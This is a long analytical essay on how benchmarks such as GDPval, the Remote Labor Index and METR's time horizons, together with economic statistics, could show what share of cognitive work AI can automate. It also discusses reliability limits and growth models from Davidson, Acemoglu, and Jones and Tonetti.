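Leaving ties aside, two equally good professionals would each win about half of their comparisons, so GPT-5.5 is well past parity on these tasks. The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and seem to be the newest official ones. OpenAI released a stronger model in September, but its *GPT-6 Astra* does not report a GDPval score. It reports results on other tests of computer work with more room for improvement, such as AutomationBench, on which the GPT-6 Astra model scored 41 percent.

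Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the work GPT-5 had lost with, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, so by this looser standard about 18 percent of its work (0.61 × 0.29) was unfit for use. GPT-5 therefore scores 39 percent if its work has to be at least as good as a professional's, and about 82 percent if it only has to be usable.

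Davidson's standard also requires automation to be profitable, and that depends on the cost of checking. On average, the professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + chance of failure × time to do the task

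For GPT-5, this comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-5.5's score and the same review time, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still had to review all its work.

The requests also give the model more help than most employees get. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* makes a similar point about occupations that depend on inferring what a client wants but hasn't said.

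### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) starts from jobs that freelancers have already done. The researchers advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, and bought past projects for $41 each on average. They collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers, discarded many, and added some work they found elsewhere online. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

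In one project, a client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Another client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplies only a recorded voiceover. Other projects involve floor plans, browser games and data dashboards. The professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, which were worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average was 29 hours and $633.

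A project counts as automated if the AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The judges agreed 94 percent of the time, but because nearly everything fails, two judges who each rejected 97 percent of the work at random would agree just as often. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every project the judges had accepted, as well as 50 of the comparisons, and found no case where the judges had wrongly preferred the human's work.

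The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that completed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent. The judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent. One video was eight seconds long instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for.

| Best system so far | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
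|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork (before July 2026) | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 15.8% | 38 |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The Center first posted 16.1 percent for Fable 5. American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The first figure corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 and the later one to 38 out of 240, so three of the last 22 projects presumably passed.

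The Index has only 240 projects, so chance alone puts a range of roughly 12 to 21 percent around the 15.8 percent score. The rise from 2.5 percent is much too large to be due to chance. The Index doesn't seem to have any later scores yet, including for GPT-6 Astra or the newer versions of Claude Fable.

Outsiders can't easily check the results, because the researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

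### How much of the rise is due to better models

The AI systems of July 2026 were tested under much more favorable conditions than those of 2025. In the first round, an attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, and the software that let models use a computer stopped after an hour by default. In July, each model had up to 24 hours, a powerful chip for tasks such as rendering, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

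The Center also added a critic, a second AI that opens the finished files, compares them with the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back for revision until it accepts the result or the money runs out. The Center found that models tend to overrate their own work, so the critic makes a larger budget more useful. The critic should also catch most failures as obvious as an eight-second video.

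The software alone can affect a model's score. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects with one set of tools and 0.8 percent with another, a difference of only two projects. The Center's update doesn't include scores for the older models under the new conditions, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise came from the models themselves.

The best clue to how much the model itself matters is the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Both Anthropic models ran in the same software with a critic, yet Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was three times as large, but it also costs more per token, and the Center raised the limit so that most projects could finish. Much of the increase is therefore probably due to the model.

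This matters more for estimating the effective FLOP gap than for measuring coverage. Davidson's definition of "readily perform" allows for new software, so if a firm gets acceptable work by adding a critic, the gain in coverage counts. But the effective FLOP gap is about how much more training AI needs, so crediting the whole gain to training would make progress look faster than it was.

Even with 15.8 percent of its projects acceptable, AI isn't necessarily cheaper than a professional. If every attempt used the full $150 budget, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable project, while a professional charges $633 on average. The real cost is lower, because many attempts use less than the full budget and clients wouldn't give AI projects it obviously can't do. But they would also have to pay someone to check the results.

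### Why AI can't yet do the judging

Human judges are expensive, so the Center built an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the agent until the overall pass rate it gave four older systems matched the human judges' 3.3 percent, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overstatement |
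|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

By the human standard, at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the automated judge accepted should have failed. A fairly small error rate can cause this. If 94 percent of projects are bad and the judge accepts one in eight of those, it will wrongly accept nearly 12 percent of all projects, about twice the 6 percent that deserve to pass.

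In a bathroom redesign project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it to notice this, which is the kind of work AI is still bad at. AI judges may overstate results even more as AI work becomes more polished on the surface. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it can help developers see which one is better, but it can't show what share of the work AI can do.

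GDPval has a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while two experts grading the same work agreed 71 percent of the time. The grader is based on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often when grading the output of OpenAI's own stronger models.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work in each test. Most GDPval tasks involve writing, research or coding, where language models are strongest, while the Index contains a lot of 3D design, video, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would have done little to distinguish between systems. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers AI's score.

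File types matter too. A GDPval result is often a single document, and a model can create a spreadsheet or slides by writing code. An Index project may require a 3D model, textures and several pictures that all show the same object. The AI has to operate professional software and look at the result to spot mistakes, such as a wall in the wrong place. In 2025, many failures happened because the systems couldn't check their own visual work.

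The standard for success also differs, though it is hard to tell how much this contributes. A GDPval grader compares two pieces of work and may prefer the better-looking one. OpenAI raised GPT-5's score by about 5 percentage points by changing its instructions, including telling it to check its files and layout more carefully. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that neat formatting helps explain why Claude did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. On the Index, a project fails if it has one serious flaw, however good the rest looks.

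Project length seems to explain little of the gap. GDPval scores fell as tasks got longer, but on the Index the models were no less likely to complete the projects that took people longest.

A third test falls between the other two in realism. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The models had to find the relevant context themselves, as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average, and Epoch AI concluded that AI could "not yet" automate its jobs. The marks give partial credit, so 65 percent isn't a pass rate. A research plan that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a person to redo it.

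### From a test score to a share of work

To get from a test score to Davidson's percentage, one has to know how much of the world's cognitive work the test represents:

coverage shown by the test = pass rate × share of pay for work like that in the test

American workers earn roughly $10.5 trillion a year, and those in the 44 GDPval occupations earn $3 trillion of it, or 29 percent. But the test doesn't represent everything they do. The table applies GPT-5.5's score of 84.9 percent under three assumptions.

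| What GDPval represents | Share of American pay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All work in the 44 occupations | 29% | 24% |
| Only the digital part, taken as 60% | 17% | 15% |
| Only the O\*NET tasks that appear in the 220 test tasks (208 of 1,470) | 4% | 3% |

The first row is too high because it includes work such as lifting patients. The last row is probably too low, since a model that can write one kind of report can usually write similar ones. The middle row is the most defensible, but it still depends on the test being typical of all digital work in these jobs, and the test leaves out meetings and messages to colleagues.

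These percentages are shares of all pay, while Davidson's 20 percent is a share of pay for cognitive work. If two thirds of American pay were for cognitive work, the middle figure would rise from 15 to 22 percent, just above his lower threshold. So the same test result can put AI on either side of 20 percent, depending on assumptions the test can't check.

The pass rate isn't weighted by pay either. General managers, registered nurses and software developers earn more than a third of the $3 trillion but account for only 15 of the 220 tasks, or 7 percent. Concierges earn less than a thousandth of the money and account for five tasks. If GPT-5.5 passed only half of the tasks in those three occupations but still averaged 84.9 percent across all 220, its pass rate weighted by pay would be about 74 percent.

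The calculation gives a much lower figure for the Index. If the 23 categories it covers accounted for 23/64 of the pay on Upwork and AI could do none of the work in the others, Fable 5's 15.8 percent would correspond to 5.7 percent of freelance work. But AI can clearly do some of the writing that the researchers excluded. If it could complete 85 percent of the projects in the three excluded writing categories, the figure would be nearly 10 percent.

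Even that is a share of freelance work, not of all cognitive work. If freelance projects like these made up 5 percent of pay for cognitive work, AI's ability to do a tenth of them would add half a percentage point to Davidson's figure. The Index gives no basis for estimating how much of the other 95 percent AI could do.

Weighting by pay would lower the Index figure as well. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects in 2025, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent. The Center's July update does not include a pay-weighted figure for Fable 5.

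A pass rate of 85 percent is also ambiguous. AI might reliably do 85 percent of the tasks and never the others, or it might do every task correctly 85 percent of the time. In the first case, a firm could hand over most of the work and stop checking it. In the second, it would have to keep checking everything, and some tasks might not be worth automating. OpenAI tries each task three times, so it could help distinguish these cases by publishing the results for each task.

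### What both tests leave out

Neither test includes physical work, so both miss the cognitive parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak.

The tests also omit long-term employment, which is a more serious gap. An employee learns over the years how a firm works, remembers why a project failed last time, and decides what to do next without a written request. Each GDPval task is a single request. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of freelance work that consist mostly of open-ended jobs, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking.

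Both tests leave out most interaction with other people. GDPval has no tasks that require communication between individuals, and the Index has no tutoring, customer service or project management. The AI can't ask what a vague sentence in the brief means, and the client never rejects the whole idea after seeing a first draft. Revising work for clients who change their minds is a large part of many freelance jobs, so a system could complete every project in the Index and still fail to satisfy many clients.

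OpenAI also left out tasks that need personal data or a company's own software, and the Index has little legal work because of privacy. This work is missing because it is hard to put in a test, so its absence doesn't show how well AI would do it, and AI might do some of it well.

Finally, the tests contain fixed sets of work, while the economy changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. The Index will therefore represent the current market less accurately over time.

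### What a test for 20, 50 or 100 percent would need

No test can show more coverage than the share of work it represents. A perfect score on GDPval would show that AI can do work accounting for at most 29 percent of American pay, so the test could show when AI reaches 20 percent coverage but not 50 percent.

To detect 20 percent coverage, researchers would need to draw cognitive tasks at random from the whole economy, with each task's chance of selection proportional to the money people earn doing it. A sample of about 700 tasks would be enough to measure 20 percent coverage to within 3 percentage points. It would have to include the easy writing that the Index left out, because the first 20 percent is probably mostly such work. By Davidson's standard, firms would also get a year to adapt, and a task would count only if using AI then saved them money after paying for computing, checking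 and mistakes.

A test for 50 percent would have to include much of what the current tests omit. Researchers might put an AI in charge of a client for six months and compare its work with that of an employee who has similar clients. The AI would have colleagues to consult, and the client would change the brief halfway through. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so 240 such trials would require about 240,000 hours of human work for comparison, 40 times as much as went into the Index.

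Random sampling is not much help in confirming that an AI can do 100 percent of the work. An AI that passed 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row could still be unable to do about 1 percent of the work, worth some $500 billion a year worldwide. Judges' errors would also matter more. If they wrongly rejected 5 percent of good work, an AI that could do everything would score 95 percent. The testers would need to have the judges grade a second professional's work too, to see what score a competent person gets. They would also do better to look for failures deliberately, by asking experienced people in every occupation to name the task that AI is least likely to manage and then testing it on that task.

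## Whether the last tasks fall with the rest

Davidson's estimate of the gap doesn't show how coverage rises between 20 and 100 percent. Gains might come steadily across all tasks, suddenly in one group of tasks after another, or quickly at first and then slowly for the remaining tasks. The table illustrates each path with invented percentages across a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

| Effective compute beyond the 20 percent threshold | Steady gains | Sudden gains, group by group | Fast gains, then a remainder |
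|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 OOM | 40% | 22% | 75% |
| 2 OOMs | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 OOMs | 80% | 63% | 96% |
| 4 OOMs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After compute grows by 2 orders of magnitude, measured coverage would be 60 percent on both of the first two paths, but the next tenfold increase would add 20 percentage points on one and 3 on the other. On the third path, AI would already do 90 percent of the work with half of the gap still to cross.

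### Moravec's landscape

Moravec's picture of AI as water rising over a landscape, where higher land is work that is harder for AI, helps to explain why the paths differ. In his 1998 essay, arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. Moravec argues that people are strong at whatever has long mattered for survival and weak at things far removed from it, so machines overtook us at arithmetic first.

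Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave almost the same date, 2047, for all tasks.

If tasks are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, each improvement in AI automates about as many new tasks as the last. If many tasks are clustered at the same level, none of them can be automated until AI reaches it, and then they all can be at once. If most tasks are easy and a few are much harder, coverage rises quickly at first, but the last few tasks require much more improvement.

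The comparison of AI progress to rising water wrongly assumes that AI is equally capable at all tasks. Developers choose what to train for, and reinforcement learning has improved AI much more on tasks where a program can check the answers.

### What 60,000 ratings show

MIT's FutureTech research group has run the broadest test of whether AI improves evenly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) call sudden gains on narrow sets of tasks "crashing waves" and broad, continuous gains "rising tides."

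They had GPT-4 select the tasks from O\*NET's list on which a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of about 150 words, each with all the information needed for an answer. Five models answered each example in up to 700 words. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 41 models released from June 2023 to August 2025.

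People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Over more than 60,000 ratings, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

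On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the best models' success rate at the "usable without edits" standard rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose about equally for short and long tasks, and across nearly all of the 22 groups of occupations. Failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030.

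This is good evidence for a rising tide, but only for some tasks. The first screening removed more than a third of O\*NET's tasks because GPT-4 rated language models as having little use in them, and those presumably include most of Moravec's peaks. The remaining tasks are simplified. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group, 69 percent, because the study covers only the text-based parts of those jobs. Legal work had the lowest, at 50 percent.

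The study also tested models only on single answers to self-contained requests. The models did not have to open files, use a firm's software or go back to a client with questions. The study can't show whether models continue to fail at particular tasks, because an average can rise smoothly while performance on some tasks doesn't improve, and each example has only five ratings, from models of different ages.

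### From 30 percent failure to 1 percent

The halving time gives a rough idea of how long the last tasks might take to automate. Suppose AI fails at 30 percent of tasks and full automation means failing at 1 percent. Getting there takes about five halvings (to 15, 7.5, 3.8, 1.9 and 0.9 percent). At 2.2 to 2.8 years each, these would take 11 to 14 years, ending between 2036 and 2039 if counted from late 2025.

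This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how failures can fall at a steady rate and still seem to leave a remainder that won't go away. The first halving removes 15 percentage points of failure and the fifth removes only one. A firm that waits for 99 percent reliability would see most of the progress in the first few years and spend the remaining years waiting for the last few points.

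Mertens and colleagues' own extrapolation is a little faster. Their formula multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each year, so the failure rate halves more quickly as failures become rarer. It reaches near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by 2035.

A 1 percent failure rate may also be too strict a target, since raters would surely reject some professionals' work. The raters in this study saw only AI answers, so the study has no failure rate for professionals. If professionals failed 5 percent of the time, AI would match them once its failure rate had halved 2.6 times, which would take about 6 to 7 years.

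Progress could slow down or speed up. Mertens and colleagues treat their projections as an upper bound, because developers may not be able to keep increasing compute at the same rate and progress in chips and algorithms may slow. But AI may also speed up its own development. According to a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, mentioned by Newsroom America, AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If progress ran twice as fast throughout, 11 to 14 years would become 5.5 to 7.

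### Small failures in long work

A low failure rate on single tasks can still be too high for work in which each step depends on the one before. If a project has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and nobody catches the mistakes, then:

chance that the whole project succeeds = pⁿ

| Chance that each step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
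| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At the success rates the MIT group projects for 2030, AI would complete ten dependent tasks in a row only 28 to 74 percent of the time.

The formula is too simple because real agents notice some of their mistakes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a version of it for METR's tests, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the work. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

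In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up this assumption after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton's formula can be written in terms of the 50 percent time horizon h:

chance of success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to an agent and a person with the same horizon.

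| Length of task | Constant chance of failing (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So AI copes better with very long tasks than Ord first thought, but people's success still falls off more slowly.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the chance of failing stays constant within each task, because easy tasks account for more of the successes as tasks get longer.

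Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally hard when it is part of a longer task. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. The task was artificial, but if the result holds more widely, pⁿ is too optimistic in one respect, because p falls as n rises.

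### Three tests that disagree about length

How success rates change with task length depends heavily on the test. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their own data and to METR's. When tasks become ten times as long, a 60 percent success rate falls to about 53 percent on their curve and about 34 percent on METR's. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer.

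Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope. Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mixing many occupations together doesn't fully explain it either, because the slope for computer and mathematical work alone is nearly as flat as the overall one.

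The most likely explanation is that the tests contain different kinds of long task. METR wants tasks that nobody could split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. In the MIT study, a task may take a person three days and still fit into a 150-word request and a 700-word answer. The person might spend most of those days finding information that the request gives the model, which would make length matter less.

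On the Remote Labor Index, whether AI can do a task depends more on the type of work than on how long it takes a person. A skilled person can transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but AI still can't do either. Yet AI can do hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes.

OpenAI's data on its own research suggest that task length does affect success in real software work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Ratios in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) imply that the agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. If both figures describe the same kind of work, the agents' success rate falls with task length about as steeply as it does in METR's tests.

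The doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the MIT study, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, yet success on tasks of any fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Because the curve was nearly flat, a small rise in success let models do much longer tasks at the same success rate. If the curve were four times as steep, like METR's, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

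METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows horizons doubling every 89 days for models since 2024, or every 109 days with the older set of tasks. AI therefore seems to have improved about three times as fast on METR's software tasks as on the MIT study's office tasks. Anyone who uses METR's trend to forecast when AI will do all cognitive work is assuming that AI will improve as fast on the rest of that work as it does on software tasks.

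### What might come last

Two of Moravec's three peaks, locomotion and hand-eye coordination, are physical. Davidson's percentage includes only the thinking part of physical work, but that part is hard too. Language models learned from text that people wrote, and no comparable record exists of what a plumber's hands feel and do. AI may well be able to do the paperwork for a repair long before it can direct the repair.

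Social interaction is the third peak, and text-based AI can already do some of it. In the MIT study, models produced usable answers for 61.5 percent of community and social service tasks. But writing one reply to a described situation is much easier than handling a difficult client for months. METR notes that most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score, and the AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks.

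Work that depends on judgement may be just as hard to automate. Besides failing to design useful tests for METR's researchers, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The difficulty can vary widely even within one company's research. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

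Failures also tend to recur on the same tasks. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent, and trying again would help more.

High reliability is a separate obstacle, because AI can be good at a task and still fail too often. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's, would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes if its chance of failing per minute were constant. With Hamilton's k of 0.6, the limit would be only about 2 minutes. Ord notes that METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring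 one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Some work needs far more than 99 percent reliability. To be 95 percent confident that an AI fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a firm would have to see about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Under Davidson's definition the firm has less than a year to adapt, so it would need more than 80 trials a day. That is feasible for checking invoices but not for managing emergencies at a chemical plant, for example, except in simulation, so AI might reach the necessary standard some time before anyone could know that it had.

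### How long the remainder could last

People who expect general AI to automate the remaining tasks quickly can cite METR's finding that time horizons in other fields follow similar exponential trends from different starting points. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Even a field whose horizon is a thousandth of software's would reach software's present level after ten doublings, or a little over three years at one doubling every four months. Davidson's point that jobs share many subtasks also suggests that the last jobs could be automated at around the same time.

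Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at software tasks. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a one in five chance that it would be above 40 hours. In November, METR estimated it at around 40 hours, using a new set of tasks.

Naam thinks such trends are a poor guide to real work. He compares the time horizons predicted from the benchmark scores of OpenAI's and Google's models with the companies' data on their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

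Naam discusses some objections to this, including that the benchmark index he used may be a poor basis for predicting horizons and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Four months is also a short period to judge a trend from. A constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more serious, because if AI improves more slowly at real work, the delay grows the longer the trend continues.

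The disagreement is mainly about whether progress on work that a program can check carries over to work that it can't. Some of it clearly does, because the MIT study found gains in almost every group of occupations. But those gains were about a third as fast as the ones METR measured, and METR's tests of judgement show that little progress has carried over to some research tasks. After AI masters most software work, the remaining tasks therefore seem more likely to take several more years than a few months, and physical work could easily take longer.

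Automated research is the main thing that could shorten this delay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system might find better ways to train AI for work with no checkable answer. However, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and developers don't yet have a good way to train AI for that kind of judgement.

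## What economic statistics would show

Economic statistics cover nearly all paid work, while tests of AI cover only a sample. If AI came to do a fifth of cognitive work, the change should therefore appear in figures governments already publish. The expected size of the change depends on how much the work left to people would limit output, and economists disagree widely about that.

### From tasks to dollars

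Workers earn about half of the world's output, so by Davidson's conversion, automating 1 percent of their work is worth about $0.5 trillion a year and automating 20 percent about $10 trillion. Spread over three years, the larger gain would add about 3 percentage points a year to world growth, roughly doubling it. Automating 1 percent over the same period would add less than 0.2 points a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Economists could therefore use national accounts to confirm that AI was doing 20 percent of the work, but would learn little from them about the first few percent.

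Company revenue is available sooner. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that the chipmaker Nvidia had taken in $115.8 billion in a quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, data-centre revenue would be roughly $430 billion a year, not far below the value of 1 percent of the world's work. But this is what AI companies and data centres spend on equipment, partly for customers they don't have yet, so it doesn't measure the value of the work AI does.

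Even the revenue AI companies earn from customers could badly understate coverage, because competition pushes the price of AI towards the cost of running it. If wages for all work totaled $50 trillion a year and AI did 20 percent of that work at a twentieth of the wages it replaced, AI companies would earn $500 billion. They would earn the same if AI did 1 percent of the work and cost as much as people do.

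Revenue can also overstate coverage. Some of it comes from students, people who want companionship, and firms that are only trying AI out. Adding up the industry's revenue counts the same money several times, since a software company pays an AI developer, which pays a data centre, which buys chips.

### How the remaining work limits output

Davidson uses the same range for GDP as for research: when AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. For example, if AI automates half of the tasks and does twice as much of that work as people did, people can double their output on the other half, so total output doubles. Output rises further if AI more than doubles its half, but a firm with ten times as many market reports gains little if it has the same number of managers to read them.

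| Share of tasks automated | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

In this model, output at least doubles each time the share of tasks left to people halves. Raising the automated share from 98 to 99 percent therefore increases output by as large a factor as raising it from 0 to 50 percent. An economy that had automated 90 percent of its tasks would still have most of its growth to come.

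The formula also overstates the early gains, because it treats all output as the product of labour. Automating 20 percent of tasks would add at least $25 trillion by this formula, compared with $10 trillion by the simple conversion. The *Takeoff speeds report* has another equation in which labour and physical capital, such as machines and buildings, each account for half of output. Under that equation, output would grow by a factor of at least the square root of 1.25. This is a gain of about 12 percent, or $12 trillion, which is close to the result of the simple conversion.

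Physical capital also limits the largest gains. Building a house takes materials and equipment that thinking cannot replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold. (The figure in the full report is about fourfold.) Output could grow further only as the economy built more machines or invented better ones, so it could not reach the million in the table soon after AI reached 99 percent.

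### Why Acemoglu expects so little

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far smaller gains. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a rule that needs only two numbers:

productivity gain = share of GDP from tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

According to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, Acemoglu starts with Eloundou and colleagues' estimate that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and counts only 23 percent of those, which leaves 4.6 percent of the economy. If AI cut the cost of that work by 15 percent on average, productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used) would rise by 0.7 percent in total. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give his result as a gain of less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade.

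Davidson's lower threshold, a fifth of all work, gives a very different answer in the same formula. That work is about 10 percent of GDP, so if AI cut its cost by 90 percent, productivity would rise by 9 percent. Acemoglu and Davidson therefore disagree much more about how much automation there will be than about how it affects output. Other economists have also changed the inputs. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a productivity gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

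*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to assess all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, the formula has no term for AI that speeds up research. It also assumes that changes are small enough to leave the rest of the economy much as it was. His number is therefore a reasonable estimate of what happens if AI makes a twentieth of the economy somewhat cheaper, but not if it does half of all cognitive work.

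### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, do consider extreme automation, and they still find that it raises output slowly. In their model every task is a "weak link": output depends most on whatever is scarcest, so unlimited amounts of some tasks still leave total output finite. If AI could do unlimited amounts of work that now accounts for a share s of GDP, output would rise by this factor:

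rise in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If it is 1 or above, no task is essential and the gain is infinite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while Davidson's exponent of 3 implies a σ of two thirds.

| Work that AI can do without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
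|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| Cognitive work, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
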